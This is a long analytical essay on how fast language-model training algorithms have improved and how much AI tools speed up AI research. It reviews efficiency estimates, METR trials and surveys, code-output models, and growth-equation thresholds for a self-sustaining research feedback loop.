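Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They began with a known scaling law for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. They then let N and D count for more with each passing year, as if later models were larger and had read more text than they really had. The growth rate that best fitted the recorded losses was their measure of progress. On this measure, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a fall of nearly threefold a year. The 95% interval ran from five to 14 months.

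This method can't detect most bursts, because it assumes a constant rate. Ho and colleagues did test for a single change in the rate, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked faster after each of these years, but the difference was large only for 2017, when the transformer appeared. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and warned that their test could easily miss a modest one.

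A simpler method compares how much compute models released at different times needed to reach the same score. Its estimates can be far off when there are few models to compare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that fivefold gain in a month implies a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

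Later estimates try to include post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers use reinforcement learning and other methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses two families of open models to estimate how much METR's time horizon lengthens with compute when the method stays the same. It then calculates how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed horizons, subtracts the growth in actual compute, and attributes the rest to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the scale behind ECI instead, and its estimates vary with the statistical method.

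| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, after Epoch updated the data |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Pretraining and some post-training | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Pretraining and some post-training | 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on method | 2 to 400 across methods |
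| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Part of the difference comes from what each estimate covers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, which a study of pretraining would miss. Training data that resembles the test also improves benchmark scores without improving loss on ordinary text.

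Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can inflate the figures further. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The figures can also be biased if the companies with the most compute have the best methods, because a statistical model may then attribute those companies' advantage to the passage of time. Epoch AI accepts that the growth rate in the 2024 study might be up to nine times too high for this reason.

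The price of using a model of fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the algorithmic part of this fall is close to the rate of algorithmic improvement in pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in prices. If so, the two rates agree largely by coincidence, and prices are not an independent check on the pretraining rate.

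### The falling cost of GPT-2

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits algorithmic progress with cutting the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019, when OpenAI trained the model, and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year.

A similar record, based on benchmark scores, partly reflects cheaper hardware. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose nanochat program beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold fall into six-fold from cheaper hardware, five-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster code and eight-fold from better data. Excluding hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The 700-fold figure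 also overstates algorithmic progress if faster chips contributed to it.

Recent gains in the speed of training a GPT-2-level model seem to come from better methods. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examined a public contest to train such a model as quickly as possible. Between 2024 and 2026, almost all the speed-up came from doing fewer operations, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

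### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find out which inventions produced the gains, because this is hard to tell from records. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with its older counterpart, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

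Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, improved efficiency 1.17-fold. A better way of encoding the positions of words improved it 1.44-fold, and new schedules for adjusting the learning rate improved it less than 1.05-fold. The largest gains, about 1.87-fold each, came from a newer optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and from moving a step that keeps signals within a manageable range.

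The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, rather than the 3.43 predicted by multiplying the separate effects. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' trend.

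They found much of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. Before transformers, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The modern transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM at a loss that small models can reach, and 26 times as efficient at a lower loss that requires more compute.

In the fitted curves, after subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, the modern transformer's loss falls as C^−0.093, where C is training compute, and the LSTM's as C^−0.067. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. A transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close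 to the modern transformer's, so later refinements reduced the compute needed by a similar factor at every size tested.

The other change whose value depends on scale corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more text. Under the Kaplan rule of 2020, a developer with ten times more compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, the developer would increase both about 3.2-fold. The two rules give similar results at moderate scale, but at the frontier the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold.

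Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these curves to the largest models of 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold. On a logarithmic scale, nearly nine-tenths of the gain comes from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as about 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates would compound to 58-fold and about 9,500-fold.

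### Measured progress without new inventions

The choice of baseline can therefore create a trend. If everyone switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then trained larger transformers each year without inventing anything new, a researcher who used LSTMs as the baseline would still record efficiency gains every year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same point more sharply with a series of ever-larger transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

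This matters for the comparison with an atomic pile because growing compute budgets are part of AI's outside source. If bigger budgets produce some of the measured efficiency growth, that growth doesn't all come from research and would slow if budgets stopped rising. In that case, estimates of the return to research, which divide efficiency growth by growth in research effort, can overstate the feedback.

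### How well does the finding hold up?

The finding depends on a very long extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with less than about 10¹⁷ operations and extended the curves to around 10²³. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold. The yearly rate would change less, to about 1.8-fold or 2.6-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain throughout this range. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap with transformers.

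The experiments also left out improvements in data, which *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) measured directly. It combined seven training recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Over the period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Newer recipes and newer data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in all. That is much less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains, so the two gains in compute efficiency seem to overlap.

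Filtering data may matter less for frontier models. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb poorer text and may lose more when filtering leaves it with less. The value of filtering would then shrink with scale, while the value of transformers grows. The study used only public data and simple tests, and it left out synthetic text and reinforcement learning.

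Epoch AI accepts that scale-dependent gains are important but doubts that they explain everything. In the year before its essay, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than larger models getting more benefit from old inventions.

Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale. They gave mixture-of-experts designs a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations from one study and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ from another. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

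### Steps, streams and thresholds

Improvements evidently come in very different sizes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. One tenfold gain equals about 13 of the 1.2-fold gains compounded. At the fourfold yearly pace Amodei guessed, a tenfold gain would be 20 months of progress at once.

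Small gains appear on nanochat's leaderboard, where successive changes cut the time to reach GPT-2's score from 3.04 hours to 2.91 and then 2.76. The transformer was a large step, which Ho and colleagues estimated as about a sevenfold gain, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The record therefore looks like a stream of small gains with a few large steps, and neither smooth feedback nor thresholds alone describes it well.

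A gain can grow with scale without appearing suddenly at a threshold. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, rises steadily with compute. When one method overtakes another, their loss curves meet at the crossing point, so a developer who always used the better method would see loss begin to fall faster there but not jump.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to a real threshold because it needs some early successes to build on, as Sun and colleagues showed with their puzzles. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) suggests that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably needs a certain scale to work well, but says the evidence is inconclusive.

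If larger compute budgets keep making new methods worthwhile, past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future rates. Forethought argues that this could lower a forecast of progress with compute held constant, because past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline figures suggest. It could also raise the forecast, because today's much larger budgets may let researchers test methods they couldn't test before, and they might find large gains even if budgets stopped growing.

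### The missing data since 2024

The public record is weakest for the years when capability growth sped up. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024, and that developers have published little about how reinforcement learning scales. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent speed-up came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

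Even complete compute figures would not settle whether gains depend on scale, because companies rarely use old methods to train models at new sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not test for scale dependence because its starting models covered too narrow a range of compute. A direct test would compare older and newer methods, including those for data and post-training, at the same several widely spaced compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips, so a large developer could repeat the comparison with thousands of times more compute.

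## How much does AI speed up AI research?

Records of algorithmic progress show how fast training methods have improved, but not how much AI systems helped to improve them. In the chain-reaction analogy, that help is the feedback from AI progress to further progress, so its size matters. Estimates of the speedup for 2026 range from about 1.5-fold to 12-fold, partly because people are measuring different things.

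If an engineer says that AI makes her ten times faster at writing a program, she is describing her speed on one task. Labour uplift covers everything a researcher does, including reading, planning and meetings, which AI may help little with. The speed of algorithmic progress compares how fast algorithmic efficiency grows with how fast it would grow without AI. The speed of overall capability progress makes the same comparison for effective compute, which also grows because companies buy more chips.

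A large speedup on some research tasks can produce only a small speedup in overall AI progress. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times faster at half of their work and no faster at the rest. Ten hours of work then takes 5.5 hours, so output rises by a factor of 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI labour does not supply more of it. If research output grows with the square root of labour and the square root of experiment compute, a simple middle case, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of √(10/5.5), or about 1.35. If better algorithms had been providing half of the growth in effective compute, the overall pace rises by half of that extra 35%, or about 17%.

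| | AI speeds up half the work tenfold | AI does half the work instantly | AI speeds up all the work tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on assisted tasks | 10 | Unlimited | 10 |
| Labour uplift | 1.8 | 2 | 10 |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.35 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| Speed of overall capability progress | 1.17 | 1.21 | 2.1 |

Making some tasks ten times faster can therefore raise the overall pace by 17% or double it, depending on how much of the work those tasks make up. The first two columns assume that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But they may write more code once it takes less time, and run checks that used to be too laborious. If extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, the labour uplift in the first column could be as high as √10, or 3.2.

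### Controlled trials

The cleanest way to measure how AI affects speed on a task is to decide at random when people may use it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is out of date because the developers used AI tools from early 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, also attributes part of the slowdown to developers' inexperience with AI. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what METR measured is still relevant because it casts doubt on every self-reported gain since.

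METR's follow-up with newer tools then showed speed-ups of only about 4% to 20%. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the true effect was probably larger, and this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks from the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose AI would cut one task from ten hours to one and make no difference to nine others. If the developer withholds that one task, the trial shows no effect.

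Many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes time per task hard to define. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour might log an hour for each task, although each took only about 20 minutes of attention.

METR (2026) tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 records of work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Seven of METR's technical staff produced the records in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

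These are speeds on assisted tasks, so they belong in the top row of the table. They leave out work that people did without the agent. They can also include jobs that nobody would have done by hand, on which little time was actually saved.

### Asking the researchers

Surveys can cover a person's whole job. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR asked how much AI had increased both the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ. If a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, she has done that task ten times faster, but she has gained very little value if the dashboard isn't important to the project.

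The median answer for speed was a factor of 3. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. It asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. Asked about value at different dates, the median respondent estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

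METR had some reason to think respondents were overstating their gains. It looked closely at the seven who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

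Staff at Anthropic report larger gains. In a poll on Claude Mythos Preview answered by about 130 of them, the median self-reported gain in output was fourfold in March 2026, according to Kwa. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail put "serial labour acceleration" closer to 1.5 than 4. This term means how much faster AI effectively makes each researcher across the whole job. Under the assumptions in the first table, a labour uplift of 4 would raise the overall pace by 50%, and one of 1.5 would raise it by 11%.

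By November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a 12-fold uplift from internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The rise from 4 to 12 could be informative even if both figures are too high, because a constant bias would not affect the trend. However, the first figure comes from a poll and the second from informal reports, and people may have meant different things by them.

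METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR judged that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. The later poll had a bigger sample, but that doesn't make respondents better at judging what they would have achieved without AI.

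### Counting code

The amount of code people produce is easier to measure than its value. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged (added to a shared codebase) an average of eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The ratio was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026.

Kwa worked out what an eightfold rise would imply about labour uplift. He assumed that researchers used to spend half of their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. The simplest model then gives

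U = M^β

where U is the labour uplift, M is the rise in code output and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

This model fixes how easily code can replace other kinds of work. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, code is useful only in a fixed proportion to everything else, as left shoes are to right shoes. The simple model has σ = 1, and higher values make replacement easier. Kwa tried a range of values:

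| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed-up per hour needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then take an enormous speed-up per hour of coding, which would also free most of their day for other things. If code replaces other work easily, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The effects cancel so closely partly by luck, since they offset each other best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold.

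At σ = 0, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. So if researchers write code only when it is worth their time, the eightfold rise rules out the fixed mix of work that gave an uplift of 1.8.

Kwa's result is more sensitive to his other assumptions. His formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time instead of half, and 4.3 if it took 70%. If AI speeds up important code less than minor code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also makes other research work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises to 3.2.

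AI may also have made the code wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on the tasks with AI. Using a middle value of 1.83, Kwa reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when the ratio was only 2.5.

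People also use AI to write programs they would never have written by hand, and some of these are barely useful. Kwa mentions a tool at METR that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks. Writing code with AI can also be fun, which may lead researchers to spend more time on it than the results justify. If AI code is one and a half times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6. Some of the extra code presumably goes into commercial products and doesn't help research.

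Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. An uplift below 2 would require large effects from wordiness, useless code or poor use of time, which he thinks unlikely. But these problems can occur together, and a moderate amount of each would bring the uplift below 2. Still, the rise in code is good evidence that AI has changed how Anthropic works.

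When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it said the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling of its overall pace of progress. Kwa sees no contradiction with his result, because labour is only one input to research. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the research speedup equals the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and a doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5. These figures are for research alone, the third row of the first table. The effect on overall capability would be smaller still, because growth in training compute also contributes to capability.

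### Research without a human in the loop

Tests that leave a whole research problem to an AI provide a different kind of evidence. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of model misbehavior, such as violating people's privacy. For each one, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to avoid it. In all ten, Claude found changes that improved scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable.

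So AI can carry out the main steps of a research project, at least when a benchmark can score the result. To estimate an uplift from this success, we would need to know how long skilled people would have taken to make the same improvements, and how many hours people spent setting up the problems. The benchmarks also gave Claude a clear target, which models lacked when they did badly at METR's evaluation-design task.

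AI shows some judgement about research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But the paper also points out that most evaluations cover software engineering, and that real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and requires coordination between projects. Rising scores can show that AI is getting closer to automating research, but not how far it still has to go.

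One recommendation is to give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If the mixed teams do best, people are still contributing something. They may be checking the AI's work or doing other parts of the job, so the experimenters need to specify how the two work together.

### Reasoning back from the pace of progress

Cotra reasons backward from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and asks how large the labour uplift must be to produce that speedup. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

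If AI speeds up the growth of algorithmic efficiency but not of training compute, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra puts the required factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The factor is 3 if algorithms had been providing half of overall progress, and 2.5 if they had been providing two-thirds. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from threefold to tenfold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the required factor is about 3.3 at the low end of that range and 2.6 at the high end.

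Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute are similarly important, as in the first table. The labour uplift therefore has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9.

That is enough only at the start. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift needs to be about 10, but calls the figure very uncertain.

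An uplift of 10 in this sense speeds up research more than having ten times as many researchers would, because large teams lose time to coordination. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside.

Her method can be written as one formula. If P is the overall pace relative to the old one, s is the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and λ is the power to which labour counts in research, then

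labour uplift at the start = (1 + (P − 1)/s)^(1/λ)

With P = 2 and s and λ both equal to 0.5, the uplift is 9. The other rows of this table each change one assumption:

| Assumption | Speed-up in algorithms needed | Labour uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Pace doubled, algorithms provide half of progress, labour and compute count equally | 3 | 9 |
| Algorithms provide two-thirds of progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
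| AI causes only 80% of the increase in pace | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Pace is 1.3 times the old one | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Pace is 3 times the old one | 5 | 25 |
| Labour matters more than compute (λ = 2/3) | 3 | 5.2 |
| Labour matters less than compute (λ = 1/3) | 3 | 27 |

METR considered both 1.3 and 3 plausible for the pace, and the uplift needed varies tenfold across that range. It would also be lower if Anthropic had expanded its experiment compute faster than before, because labour would then account for less of the pace. If ideas get harder to find more slowly than Cotra expects, the uplift needed today would stay closer to the starting figure.

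Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff report. The match is weak support, because reasonable assumptions could have given almost any number from 3 to 27, and staff estimates have their own problems.

Her figure fits less easily with the code counts. Under the first table's assumptions, Kwa's central uplift of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026 makes algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast and raises the overall pace by about 29%. The code ratio of late 2025 gives an uplift of about 1.6 and raises the overall pace by only 13%. METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered more in that early period, so the two approaches need not conflict about 2025.

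They do conflict over 2026, unless uplift has risen very quickly since the spring or AI now helps with much more than code. In Kwa's simple model, the uplift is the square root of the gain in code multiplied by the gain in everything else. Reaching 10 through code alone would require a hundredfold rise in useful code. A 30-fold rise would be enough if everything else rose a little over threefold. We would therefore expect an uplift of 10 to show up in how researchers plan experiments and interpret results, as well as in how much they program.

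Some well-informed people had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt predicted a speed-up factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. Either those forecasts underestimated how quickly labour uplift would grow, or the capability index overstates the doubling. The code counts and surveys aren't precise enough to tell which.

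### Measuring uplift better

The easiest improvement would be to ask better questions. METR recommends that AI companies ask how much value AI adds instead of how much time it saves, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, because they may judge more objectively than individual researchers. Surveying the same people repeatedly would show whether the gains they forecast match the gains they later report.

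Companies could use their own records to adjust code counts for length and usefulness, which would make the counts more informative. Kwa suggests also measuring how researchers divide their time. The share of time spent coding varies so widely in his table, from 17% to 95%, that even a rough measurement would show how easily code replaces other work.

One of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose is how researchers spend their time. Software would classify what is on researchers' screens, separating direct research from instructing AI and reviewing its output. A large shift towards supervising AI would be strong evidence of automation, but the software raises privacy concerns and would miss the thinking researchers do away from their desks.

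Companies already have most of the information needed for several of the other metrics. One is computing's share of total research spending, which should rise as AI replaces labour. Another is how a company allocates its computing power, since automated research would use more of it to run AI models internally. The number of human researchers is less reliable, because people may become more valuable while they are still needed for some tasks, and companies could keep hiring until automation is nearly complete.

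Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how much the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls each year. This measures algorithmic progress more directly than any survey, but it can't show whether AI caused the improvement. Combining it with records of time and compute use would help. So would counting defects in AI-written code and analyses, because measuring only the volume of output would overstate AI's contribution to research.

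Some of these figures would reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has begun to report on contributors' productivity, the role of AI in development and its ability to oversee AI agents. Anthropic has not proposed levels at which these figures would trigger limits.

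None of these metrics directly measures what researchers would have achieved without AI. A company could test this by randomly choosing some research teams to work without its newest models for a month. METR has suggested a smaller version, in which survey respondents say what they would accept in return for losing AI for a month, and some of them then actually lose it. The larger the uplift, the more work is lost in such experiments. A team without AI loses half a month's work if the uplift is 2, and nine-tenths if it is 10.

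## Is the feedback from AI to AI research strong enough to sustain itself?

Labour uplift measures how much AI adds to research now. Whether the feedback can sustain itself also depends on how much improvement the extra research produces, and on how much the improved AI then adds to research. Progress can keep speeding up without more people or chips only if the feedback gain is above 1. Economists worked out how to calculate this gain long before AI could do research.

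### A growth equation for ideas

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe how research effort turns into better technology, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In it, algorithmic efficiency, A, rises at a rate proportional to

R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where R is research effort. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas get to find. If β is 0, a fixed team can improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

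When β is above 0, efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. If effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. At a return of 1.5, 1% more cumulative effort eventually makes algorithms 1.5% more efficient.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R turns the expression into A^(1 + λ − β). Percentage growth then rises with A only if λ/β > 1. In this simple case, the return to research, λ/β, is the feedback gain.

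The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| Return to research | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 months | 18 months | 73 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 10 months | 21 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |

Below the threshold, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Returns of 0.8 and 1.2 produce visibly different results within a few doublings, unlike Yudkowsky's multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001.

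### How much harder do ideas get?

Bloom and colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). As Cunningham and colleagues report, these industries needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate, so β is above 0. Thorstad used the same pattern to question whether runaway AI progress is possible.

But the threshold depends on λ/β, and a β above 0 is compatible with a high return, as Thorstad's example of the chip industry shows. If capacity doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research productivity fell 18-fold, so steady growth took 18 times the effort, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. This didn't set off an explosion, presumably because better chips supplied only a small part of the effort to improve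 chips.

For software, the return is harder to estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects estimates for computer chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), computer vision (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), and both vision and language models (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

| Field | Return to research | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
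| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1. Eth and Davidson's estimate, which draws on several kinds of AI, runs from 1 to 4. Their Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), compares how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. It estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, for both training and running language models. If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, roughly the recent rate at leading laboratories, a six-month doubling time gives a return of 1.6 and an eight-month one gives 1.2.

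Eth and Davidson add that measures of efficiency leave out new abilities, which have done more to make AI useful than lower costs have. Counting new abilities would raise the return, but other corrections would lower it. Laboratories' computing power for experiments has grown along with their staff, and if it grew faster, total effort rose more than headcount did. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some of the measured efficiency gains depended on larger training runs, so research alone did not produce them.

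### When better AI also pays for chips

AI has a second route back to its own improvement. Better models earn money, the money buys chips, and the chips make better models. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) worked out the threshold for any number of linked loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

Suppose that a 1% improvement in software eventually brings a further 0.6% improvement in software and 0.4% more chips, while 1% more chips brings 0.5% better software and a further 0.5% more chips. Neither could sustain growth alone, because a 1% increase in either brings less than 1% more of the same. But together they can. If we start with a 1% improvement in software, the next round brings 0.6% better software and 0.4% more chips, the one after brings 0.56% and 0.44%, and later rounds settle at about 0.556% and 0.444%, without growing or shrinking further.

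Each round multiplies the settled mix by the dominant eigenvalue of the table of responses, which is exactly 1 in this example. Reactor physicists calculate k in the same way. Because neutrons differ in speed and position, physicists tabulate how many neutrons of each kind follow from one neutron of any given kind, and k is the table's dominant eigenvalue. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use a matrix of how strongly each stock affects the growth of the others, and its threshold is also a dominant eigenvalue of 1.

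The feedback loop through chips is much slower than the one through software. If the total gain exceeds 1 only when chips are included, growth is limited by how quickly new factories can be built, as a reactor just above critical is limited by its delayed neutrons. A gain above 1 from software alone would correspond to Yudkowsky's prompt k above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore concentrate on the software loop. The economic loops are also hard to measure. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors finance most of their spending, so the money available depends on expectations as well as on what the models can do.

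### Enough AI researchers, and able enough

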